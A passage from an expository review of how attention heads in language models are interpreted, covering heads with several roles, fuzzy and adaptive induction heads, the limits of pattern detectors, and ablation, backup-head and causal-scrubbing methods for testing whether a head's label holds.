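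The features differ between these settings, so the head might have many functions that happen to follow one template. One piece of evidence against this is that the head's key weights bring several kinds of "relevant content" feature close together, although these features are nearly unrelated in the model's activations. For the line-width head, the features most closely connected to a year feature are all about years.

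Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad role, identifying what the text is about to mention again. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. A detector for this role would also be difficult to write, since no simple rule about words determines which content is relevant.

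The third head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues guessed that it attends to the name that doesn't belong, and wrote 185 sentences that each call five cities "all cities in" a country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Choosing among the five at random would give 20%.

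The head's weights support this result. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. With the average over all countries or cities subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. The head therefore seems to suppress attention between a country and its own cities, and the effect is clearly not just a coincidence in the 185 sentences.

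On ordinary text, however, the rule only partly explains the head's behavior. Some passages that activate the head aren't about places, and in others it attends between places from the same region with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". This looks meaningless without knowing that an earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts.

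With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87. A mismatch between countries therefore can't be the only reason for the strong attention from "Ivory". A detector that uses only the words could not have marked this cell.

### How common several roles are

Luger and colleagues didn't choose their heads at random, so these cases don't show how many heads have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated the share for GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into features. The paper examined the ten features most closely associated with each head and took unrelated features as evidence that the head performs several tasks. It reports that over 90% of heads perform at least two tasks, though its table gives 81.9%.

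The difference matters less than the difficulty of deciding what counts as one task. The annotator classified one head as having several roles because some of its contexts were unrelated, but according to the paper, it could also be described as a general "context" head. Broader categories would lower the percentage. The estimate is good evidence that narrow labels are incomplete for most heads in GPT-2 small, but weaker evidence that most heads do unrelated things.

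A successor head promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". *Successor Heads* (2023) collected ordinary passages where one such head, L12H0, was particularly important for predicting the next token. In some of them, the head promoted the successor of an earlier token, but in others it promoted an acronym of earlier words or repeated an earlier token. The paper then calculated how much of the head's improvement to the predictions came from each behaviour.

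*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to naming heads after the tasks used to find them. It argues that a catalogue of separate types hides how heads are related and doesn't allow for heads with several meanings. This criticism fits the answer-selection head well, since it would be listed under "multiple choice", "sentiment" and "dialogue" even though it may be doing the same thing each time.

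### Matches that a literal detector misses

The usual induction detector detects exact repeats of a token. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often match exact tokens, but heads in the middle layers use looser matches, which they call fuzzy induction. Besides the head that links rhyming lines, they found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Another kind matches the first item of one list with the first item of another.

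The rhyming head shows how similar such a head can be to a literal induction head. At "gleam", its query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. The key at the earlier line break, after "dream", contains a feature for following an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the corresponding features would be "the current token is X" and "the previous token was X". When the rhyming head attends to the earlier line break, it promotes another line break as the next token, as a literal induction head would.

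The induction score doesn't count these matches because it only covers repeated tokens. A fuzzy head can still score high if it also matches exact repeats, as the rhyming head does in phrases like "I'm". If it rarely matches exact repeats, a search using the score may miss it. So the score can help find induction heads, but a low score isn't evidence that a head does nothing like induction.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes a search that didn't depend on repeated tokens. The researchers replaced the distant context a head received with text from another passage, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores. These heads are worth testing with a wider detector, though the comment doesn't establish whether they perform a looser form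 of induction or something else.

### Random tokens compared with ordinary text

Repeated random tokens keep the usual relationships between words from interfering with the test, which is one reason *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses them. But random strings also remove almost everything else a head might respond to. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction when nothing else in the input is useful. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 all rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying on random strings. But in the sentences about Mary and John, only the last two, which are "name movers", promote the answer directly. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers also affect next-token predictions on repeated random strings,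 though some lower the probability of the correct next token.

Large models show a similar overlap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. If we labelled the top 10% of heads by induction score as induction heads, we would therefore include many whose more distinctive role is representing the task.

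*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* tested SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, on random strings of text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of both. The prefix-matching heads were distributed similarly in all three cases, although the scores differed in strength, so the function evidently carries over from text to speech tokens. Because all three tests used random strings, they don't show what the same heads do with real sentences or recordings.

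In GPT-2 small, L5H1's deviation rises sharply when a passage of random tokens repeats, and Vig and Belinkov had already found that the head attends to words in repeated phrases in ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Evidence from both kinds of text makes its label much safer than one based only on random tokens.

### Induction heads that differ in their use of context

Heads with similar induction scores can behave differently when a token has occurred more than once before. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 mostly attended to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 divided its attention roughly equally among all the repetitions, and head 7 did much the same but attended to the tokens around each match.

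Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, so that it no longer helped to predict the text. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. The demonstration used only one phrase and one model, but it shows that these two heads respond to more than a single matching token.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They first identified induction heads with the usual test of random tokens repeated twice. They then ordered a few tokens into several fixed blocks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and built sequences by arranging the blocks at random. Because "c" comes before "a" in one block and before "b" in another, a head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" can't predict which comes next.

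In all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, some induction heads learned during the sequence to attend to the token from the matching kind of block. These adaptive heads were in later layers than the induction heads that didn't learn. The original test couldn't distinguish the two kinds because it used a string of different tokens that occurs only twice, so each token has just one earlier successor to attend to.

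The difference also appeared in ordinary language. One prompt mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "how much I liked San". Head 19-3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio", while head 2-3 attended about equally to both cities. Results over 32 prompts supported this. A literal induction detector marks both cities, so a head would score the same for attending to the wrong city as for attending to the right one.

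Saanum and colleagues also found that a head with a simple attention pattern can be part of a more complex function. Head 13-4 in the same model always attends to the previous token. When they removed 13-4's output, induction head 14-3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right kind of block. "Previous-token head" correctly describes where 13-4 attends, but the head passes on information about more than one earlier token.

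### Effects that change with the subject

A head can also have opposite effects on different subjects. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that state something false, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. They measured whether each head's output favoured the false answer from the prompt or the true one.

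In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. It favoured neither strongly for organisations. Its average effect over the whole dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 between prompts. The effect of L18H10 also changed direction between subjects and averaged 0.00. Ranking heads by their average effect would therefore miss two heads that considerably influence individual answers.

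The most influential heads in GPT-2 varied in strength between subjects but kept the same direction. Campregher and colleagues suggest that larger models have more specialised heads, but acknowledge that two models from different families aren't enough to establish this.

An earlier study called some of these heads factual recall heads because strengthening their attention to the false answer made the model more likely to give the true one. Campregher and colleagues tested this label by replacing the false statements with true ones and strengthening the same heads. GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten, which should not have happened if the heads recalled facts. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, which looks like recalling facts only when the text to be copied is false.

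A head's role may also depend on the language of the text. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) disables heads one after another and reports that some matter specifically for English, some for Hindi and some for both. A study that tested only English prompts couldn't distinguish an English-specific head from one that matters for both languages.

### Whether a narrow label is still true

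One could reply that a narrow label remains true within its domain. The line-width head does help measure lines, and the third head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does pick out foreign cities in lists. Someone who only wants to explain how a model completes such lists may not need to know what the head does in a football report.

The reply works if the researcher keeps the domain in the label. "Attends to the foreign city in lists of this form" is a well-supported description, but "the odd-one-out head" also covers text that nobody tested. Even a small change to the text can make a label fail, as happened with the factual recall heads when the prompts kept the same wording and subjects and only the truth of the first statement changed.

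In a comment on the LessWrong post *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip trigrams*, someone who worked at Anthropic in its early days describes studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared at once, but the explanation did not hold on the full range of training text, where the components often mainly did other things. The commenter calls the investigation very casual, so this evidence is anecdotal.

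The discussion also distinguishes an imprecise label from a component with several functions. Suppose a neuron seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The neuron does only one thing, but the description was too narrow. The answer-selection head may have the same problem, in which case it needs a better description. The line-width head does seem to have several functions, so it needs several descriptions.

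The same commenter says that most induction heads are at least mainly induction heads, based on informally browsing many random examples. Fuzzy and adaptive induction are compatible with this, since they refine induction rather than add unrelated functions. The view is reasonable, but it depends on what share of a head's activity the label "induction" covers, which a researcher can measure.

### A check on ordinary text

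The measurement needs a broad collection of text and a sample from the whole range of attention strength:

1. For every reading token, record the largest weight it gives to any token other than the first, where the head may simply be resting.
2. Divide the reading tokens into bands by this weight and draw the same number from each band, using as many different documents as possible.
3. Check whether the detector marks the token that received this weight. If it doesn't, write down what the head seems to be doing.
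4. Multiply the share explained in each band by the number of reading tokens in that band, and add up the results.

Here is an invented example with a million reading tokens. In 900,000 of them, no token other than the first gets a weight above 0.1. The rest look like this:

| Largest weight | Reading tokens | Explained in the sample | Estimated total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 60,000 | 10 of 100 | 6,000 |
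| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30,000 | 30 of 100 | 9,000 |
| Above 0.6 | 10,000 | 90 of 100 | 9,000 |
| **All three bands** | 100,000 | | 24,000 |

The detector explains an estimated 24% of the head's activity across all three bands, though looking only at the strongest examples would suggest 90%. If the sampled cases are independent, the standard error of the 24% estimate is about 2 percentage points, so reading 300 cases is enough for a useful answer. Checking the same cases against a simple positional rule shows how much of the 24% can be explained without the hypothesised function.

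The opposite count starts from the detector. Suppose it marks a cell in 40,000 of the million rows, and the head attends most to the marked token in 24,000 of them, again leaving out the first token. The head then follows the pattern in 60% of the marked rows. Reporting both figures distinguishes a head that also does many other things from one that often fails to follow the pattern. If the function is rare in the text, the researcher may need to sample extra marked rows. If it could depend on subject or language, the researcher should count each subject or language separately.

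Checking individual cases can also reveal when an average is misleading. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found that head L6H2 in GPT-2 small seemed to respond unusually to the names of months when results were averaged over all uses of each word. When the paper compared individual occurrences, the difference was only 0.007, with a p-value of 0.75. The same comparison easily detected another head's sensitivity to dates, so the test wasn't just too weak.

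The unexplained cases can suggest a wider detector, for example one that accepts rhymes as well as repeated words. The researcher then has to test this detector on new text, because the idea for it came from the old sample. Constructed prompts are useful at this stage because the researcher can vary one thing at a time. Someone browsing passages would probably never have found that the line-width head stops at 1986.

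*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used a related procedure in a small model. It replaced a head's output with its average, selected the 1,000 tokens from 100,000 training samples whose predictions worsened most, and tried to assign each token to a known pattern. This covers several functions at once but, like a list of top examples, leaves out weaker cases.

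The data for such checks is now easy to get. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models, offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anyone can download the scores and the passages, which come from a version of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The site's search lists the heads with the highest induction scores, but judging a label also requires reading the passages where the head attends only weakly.

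## Whether the chosen head affects the model's output

A high detector score doesn't show that a model uses the head, because the head's effect also depends on what the head writes and whether later layers use that output. Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it. An ablation study of GPT-2 small picked out mostly different heads from those that induction detectors find.

### What an attention map leaves out

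A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Ignoring a final normalisation step, a head reading from token i adds this much to the logit of token t:

```
contribution(t) = Σ_j a(i,j) · ( u_t · W_O v_j )
```

Here a(i,j) is the attention weight, v_j the value vector of token j, W_O the head's output matrix, and u_t the vector the model uses to compute the logit of t. A detector uses only the attention weights, so reversing the sign of W_O would not change the head's attention map or detector score, but the head would then lower every logit it used to raise.

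GPT-2 small contains heads that differ in roughly this way. In the sentences about Mary and John, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to "Mary" and make it more likely as the next word. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but make those names less likely. Wang and colleagues passed 1,000 names through each head's value and output matrices to test its output. For the first three heads, the name was among the five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the other two, it was among the top five 98% of the time after they reversed the sign of the output.

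A head that matches a pattern only weakly can also affect the output. Head 5.8 puts less than 10% of its attention on the token that the induction pattern marks in these sentences, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would reject it, yet the head contributes to the right answer through later heads.

Attention patterns and interventions sometimes identify the same heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one head sends to another, to look for the heads that supply GPT-2 small's induction heads with information about the preceding token. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also have the highest previous-token scores in the model on random text.

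Olsson and colleagues' copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to the other tokens in a random string. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* compares attention scores with causal copying scores head by head and reports a significant but noisy correlation. An attention score is therefore a poor substitute for testing what an individual head writes.

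### Removing heads one at a time

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) measured the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a simple copying task. For example, after "river chair music bread. river chair music", the next word should be "bread". Huang made 200 such prompts, used half to select heads and kept the other half for testing.

For each head, Huang set the output to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The five heads with the largest effects on the first half were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. Huang then compared their average effect on the second half with that of 1,000 random sets of five heads, and of 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer:

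| Heads, removed one at a time | Average fall in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the other two cover the middle 90% of the sets. A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third, typically from 44% to 29%. None of the random sets caused as large a fall, so the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws.

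That p-value is less informative than it seems, because the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so the five selected heads were bound to rank near the top again. If they were exactly the top five on the second half, no random set could beat them. The comparison confirms that some heads reliably matter more than others, which most people would have expected.

A more informative test is whether removing these heads harms copying more than it harms other tasks. Huang compared copying with adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats on average, two thirds of the effect on copying. The gap between the two effects was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets of heads, but the p-value was 0.078. In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to in advance,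 the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the selected heads did affect copying more than addition, by 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that the GPT-2 heads have a real effect that holds on new prompts, but that there is no stable evidence the effect is specific to copying.

Addition is a weak control here because GPT-2 small can't do it. The model got none of the 200 sums right and typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.06%. A fall from that level is hard to compare with a fall from 44%. A task that the model performs about as confidently as copying would have been better.

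Huang also selected heads by their effect on copying, not by the difference in their effect between the tasks. This favours heads that matter for every task, so GPT-2 small could still have copying-specific heads whose individual effects are too small to reach the top five.

### The heads that induction detectors find

Wang and colleagues computed induction scores for the heads of GPT-2 small on strings of 100 random tokens, with each string repeated once. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five highest-scoring heads, and neither is on Huang's list. Three of Huang's heads are in layer 0, so they can't use the usual induction mechanism, which needs an earlier head to supply information about the previous token. The two top fives can therefore share at most L1H3 and L11H0. The four heads whose behaviour changed most when a passage was repeated, in an experiment described earlier, are also in layers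 5 to 7.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that early heads affect almost everything the model does later. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* zeroes a single head in layer 0 while GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary sentence about language processing. The model's average loss per token rises from 3.999 to 5.453 nats, although the sentence contains little to copy. (The notebook's text mentions head 7, but its code zeroes head 8.) This is only one sentence, but it shows how a head can matter greatly for a copying task without having anything to do with copying.

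The prompts may also contribute. In Huang's format, the right word is always four tokens back, so a head that attends at a fixed distance could find it. It is also the only one of the four words that hasn't yet been repeated, so the model could find it by elimination, much as it finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated "John". L0H10, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, might help with this elimination. Huang didn't test either explanation. Both shortcuts would be much less useful in longer strings where the distance varies and several words haven't yet been repeated.

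### Zeroing a head and other ways to remove it

Zeroing a head's output can worsen the model's predictions even if the head carries no information about the text. Suppose a head adds the same vector to every token in every text. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it disrupts them and makes the head look important. Replacing the head's output with its average would change nothing, showing that the head doesn't respond to the text.

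| Replacement for the head's output | What it removes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head writes | Later layers receive activations unlike any from training |
| Average over many texts | Whatever varies between those texts | The result depends on which texts go into the average |
| Output from another text | Whatever differs between the two texts | The other text brings in information of its own |

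Wang and colleagues found zeroing noisy in practice, so they used averages instead. They took these from sentences with three different names, because averaging over the original sentences, where one name occurs twice, would have preserved the signal from heads that detect a repeated name. Huang acknowledges that some of the measured effects could come from the unusual activations that zeroing creates, and mentions averaging as a check that the study didn't run.

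A more basic mistake is to remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes all the heads together. With z_h for the output of head h and W_h for its part of that matrix, the result is

```
layer output = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_12 z_12
```

Removing a head correctly means setting its z_h to zero before the multiplication. Huang found existing code that instead set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero afterwards, when each number already combines output from every head. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correctly measured ones. The two top-five lists shared no heads, though two unrelated lists of five would also share none about 84% of the time.

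Splitting the prompts in half probably wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because it affects both halves equally. Huang's code now checks before each run that the intervention zeroes the requested head's numbers and leaves the others unchanged.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but the probability it gives a word can fall by a third while that word still ranks first, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Its accuracy on addition was 0%, so it couldn't fall any further. Huang used log-probabilities throughout because they still change in both cases.

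### Backup heads

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy "Mary" to the answer, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

Other heads had begun to supply the name. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them and called them backup heads. Four had resembled the removed heads all along, while two had attended equally to both names. Head 10.7, which normally makes the right name less likely, now made it slightly more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but didn't test this.

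Here is an invented example with two heads that can replace each other:

| Heads removed | Logit gap | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| A | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 8 |

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 may be missing from Huang's list because GPT-2 small has several induction heads, and the others may compensate when one is removed. A ranking based on removing one head at a time would then put both heads near the bottom.

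The remedy is to remove heads in groups, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million groups of five. A pattern detector's high-scoring heads can help researchers choose which group to remove, because heads with the same attention pattern are the most plausible substitutes for each other.

Even a careful search can miss some redundancy. Wang and colleagues' final account of the task contained 26 heads, including the backups. They compared it with the full model by removing the same groups of heads from both. For most groups they tried, the resulting logit gaps were similar. But when they searched for the worst case, they found groups for which the gaps differed by up to 3.09, compared with the full model's normal gap of 3.56.

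### How much of a head's effect the simple account explains

If removing an induction head harms the model's predictions, the head matters, but it may not work the way its label implies. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how the head works. A researcher specifies which information the head is supposed to use, then replaces all its other inputs with inputs from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

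Researchers applied this method to a small model with two layers of eight heads each. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers tested only the predictions made after tokens where induction is especially helpful. Running the two heads on an unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and the researchers scored each explanation by how much of that contribution it preserved.

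In the textbook account, the query contains only the current token, the key contains only what the previous-token head copied from one token back, and the value contains only the token to be copied. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together. These are the percentages of the contribution recovered:

| Information the heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
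| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Plus the average influence of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Plus the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Plus the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| The same, with a simpler rule for three of the four | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The textbook account recovers only about a third of what the heads contribute. Its weakest part is the query, which recovers just half when it depends only on the current token. Letting the query depend on three tokens helps, probably because a match on two tokens in a row is better evidence of a repeat than a match on one.

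The explanation in the fourth row recovers the most but explains less, because it lets four first-layer heads operate normally without describing what they do. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the last row, the researchers replaced this behavior with a rule that these heads always attend to the current token itself, and dropped the extra detail about keys. This much more specific explanation still recovered 86%.

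In every row, multiplying the three separate percentages gives almost exactly the combined one. For the textbook account, 0.51 · 0.79 · 0.90 is 0.36. Three claims that each look fairly accurate can therefore make a poor explanation when combined, and someone who tested only the value would have greatly overestimated how good the explanation was.

Scherlis's earlier figure of about 65% for the simple induction pattern came from a test that fixed where the heads attend, while this one restricts the information that can determine where they attend. Neither figure is a true share, because a replacement can also improve the model's predictions or make them worse than removing the heads would. Both come from models far smaller than GPT-2, so they show that the textbook account can be seriously incomplete, but not how incomplete it is in current models.

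### Ranking heads first and removing them afterwards

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, treat the ranking of heads as exploratory and a separate removal test as confirmatory. They wanted to make Qwen3-1.7B more efficient on long texts by keeping ordinary attention only in the heads that need it. They did not choose these heads by attention pattern, because later layers can override a head that attends strongly to the right token, and a head with diffuse attention can carry the crucial information.

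For the ranking, they hid a fact such as a number in a long text and asked the model for it. They then made a second version with a different number of the same length. For each head, they ran the first version with that head's output taken from the second. With m for the logit of the right number minus that of the other one:

```
importance = (m_original − m_replaced) / (m_original − m_altered)
```

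For example, if m is 6 for the original text, −6 for the altered one and 3 after the replacement, the head's importance is 3/12, or 0.25. Tan and colleagues held the outputs of later attention layers fixed during this step so that other heads couldn't compensate. They used path patching to find heads that affect the output only through later heads.

Of the model's 448 heads, 29 had an average importance of at least 0.01, and 407 were below 0.005. Eight texts were enough to identify a stable set of important heads, but their exact ranks were less stable. Tan and colleagues warn that backup heads make individual heads look less important than they are, so the team relies on the set rather than the order within it.

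The confirmatory test measures how often the model's written answer is right after heads are removed in order of importance, which is closer to what the researchers care about. Removing the top four or five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy almost perfect. The random heads came from the whole model, so a comparison with random heads from the same layers as the important ones would have been stricter.

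Their finished models show how much the choice of control matters. Tan and colleagues kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, replaced it with linear attention in the rest and retrained the model. These are the percentages of single hidden facts that each version found:

| How they chose the heads to keep | Normal text lengths | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| At random, whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 |
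| At random, within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 |
| By importance, within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| By importance, whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 |

Choosing which heads to keep by their importance across the whole model beats choosing at random by 39 points on texts of normal length. But random choice can leave some layers without any ordinary attention, which is harmful in itself. When every layer keeps the same number of heads, the advantage shrinks to 4 points, and it disappears on longer texts. The number of heads kept in each layer seems to have mattered more here than which heads were kept.

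The same division works for a search with a pattern detector. The detector supplies the exploratory ranking, and a confirmatory test for GPT-2 small's induction heads could look like this:

1. Choose the group of heads with the highest induction scores, and fix it before running any removals.
2. On new text, replace the outputs of the whole group with averages.
3. Measure the log-probability of the right token on passages that repeat and on similar passages that don't.
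4. Do the same for many random groups with the same number of heads from each layer.

If the chosen group matters for induction, removing it should widen the gap between the two kinds of passage far more than removing the random groups does. If removing the chosen group harms the model's output equally on both kinds of passage, the model needs these heads, but the detector's label doesn't explain why.
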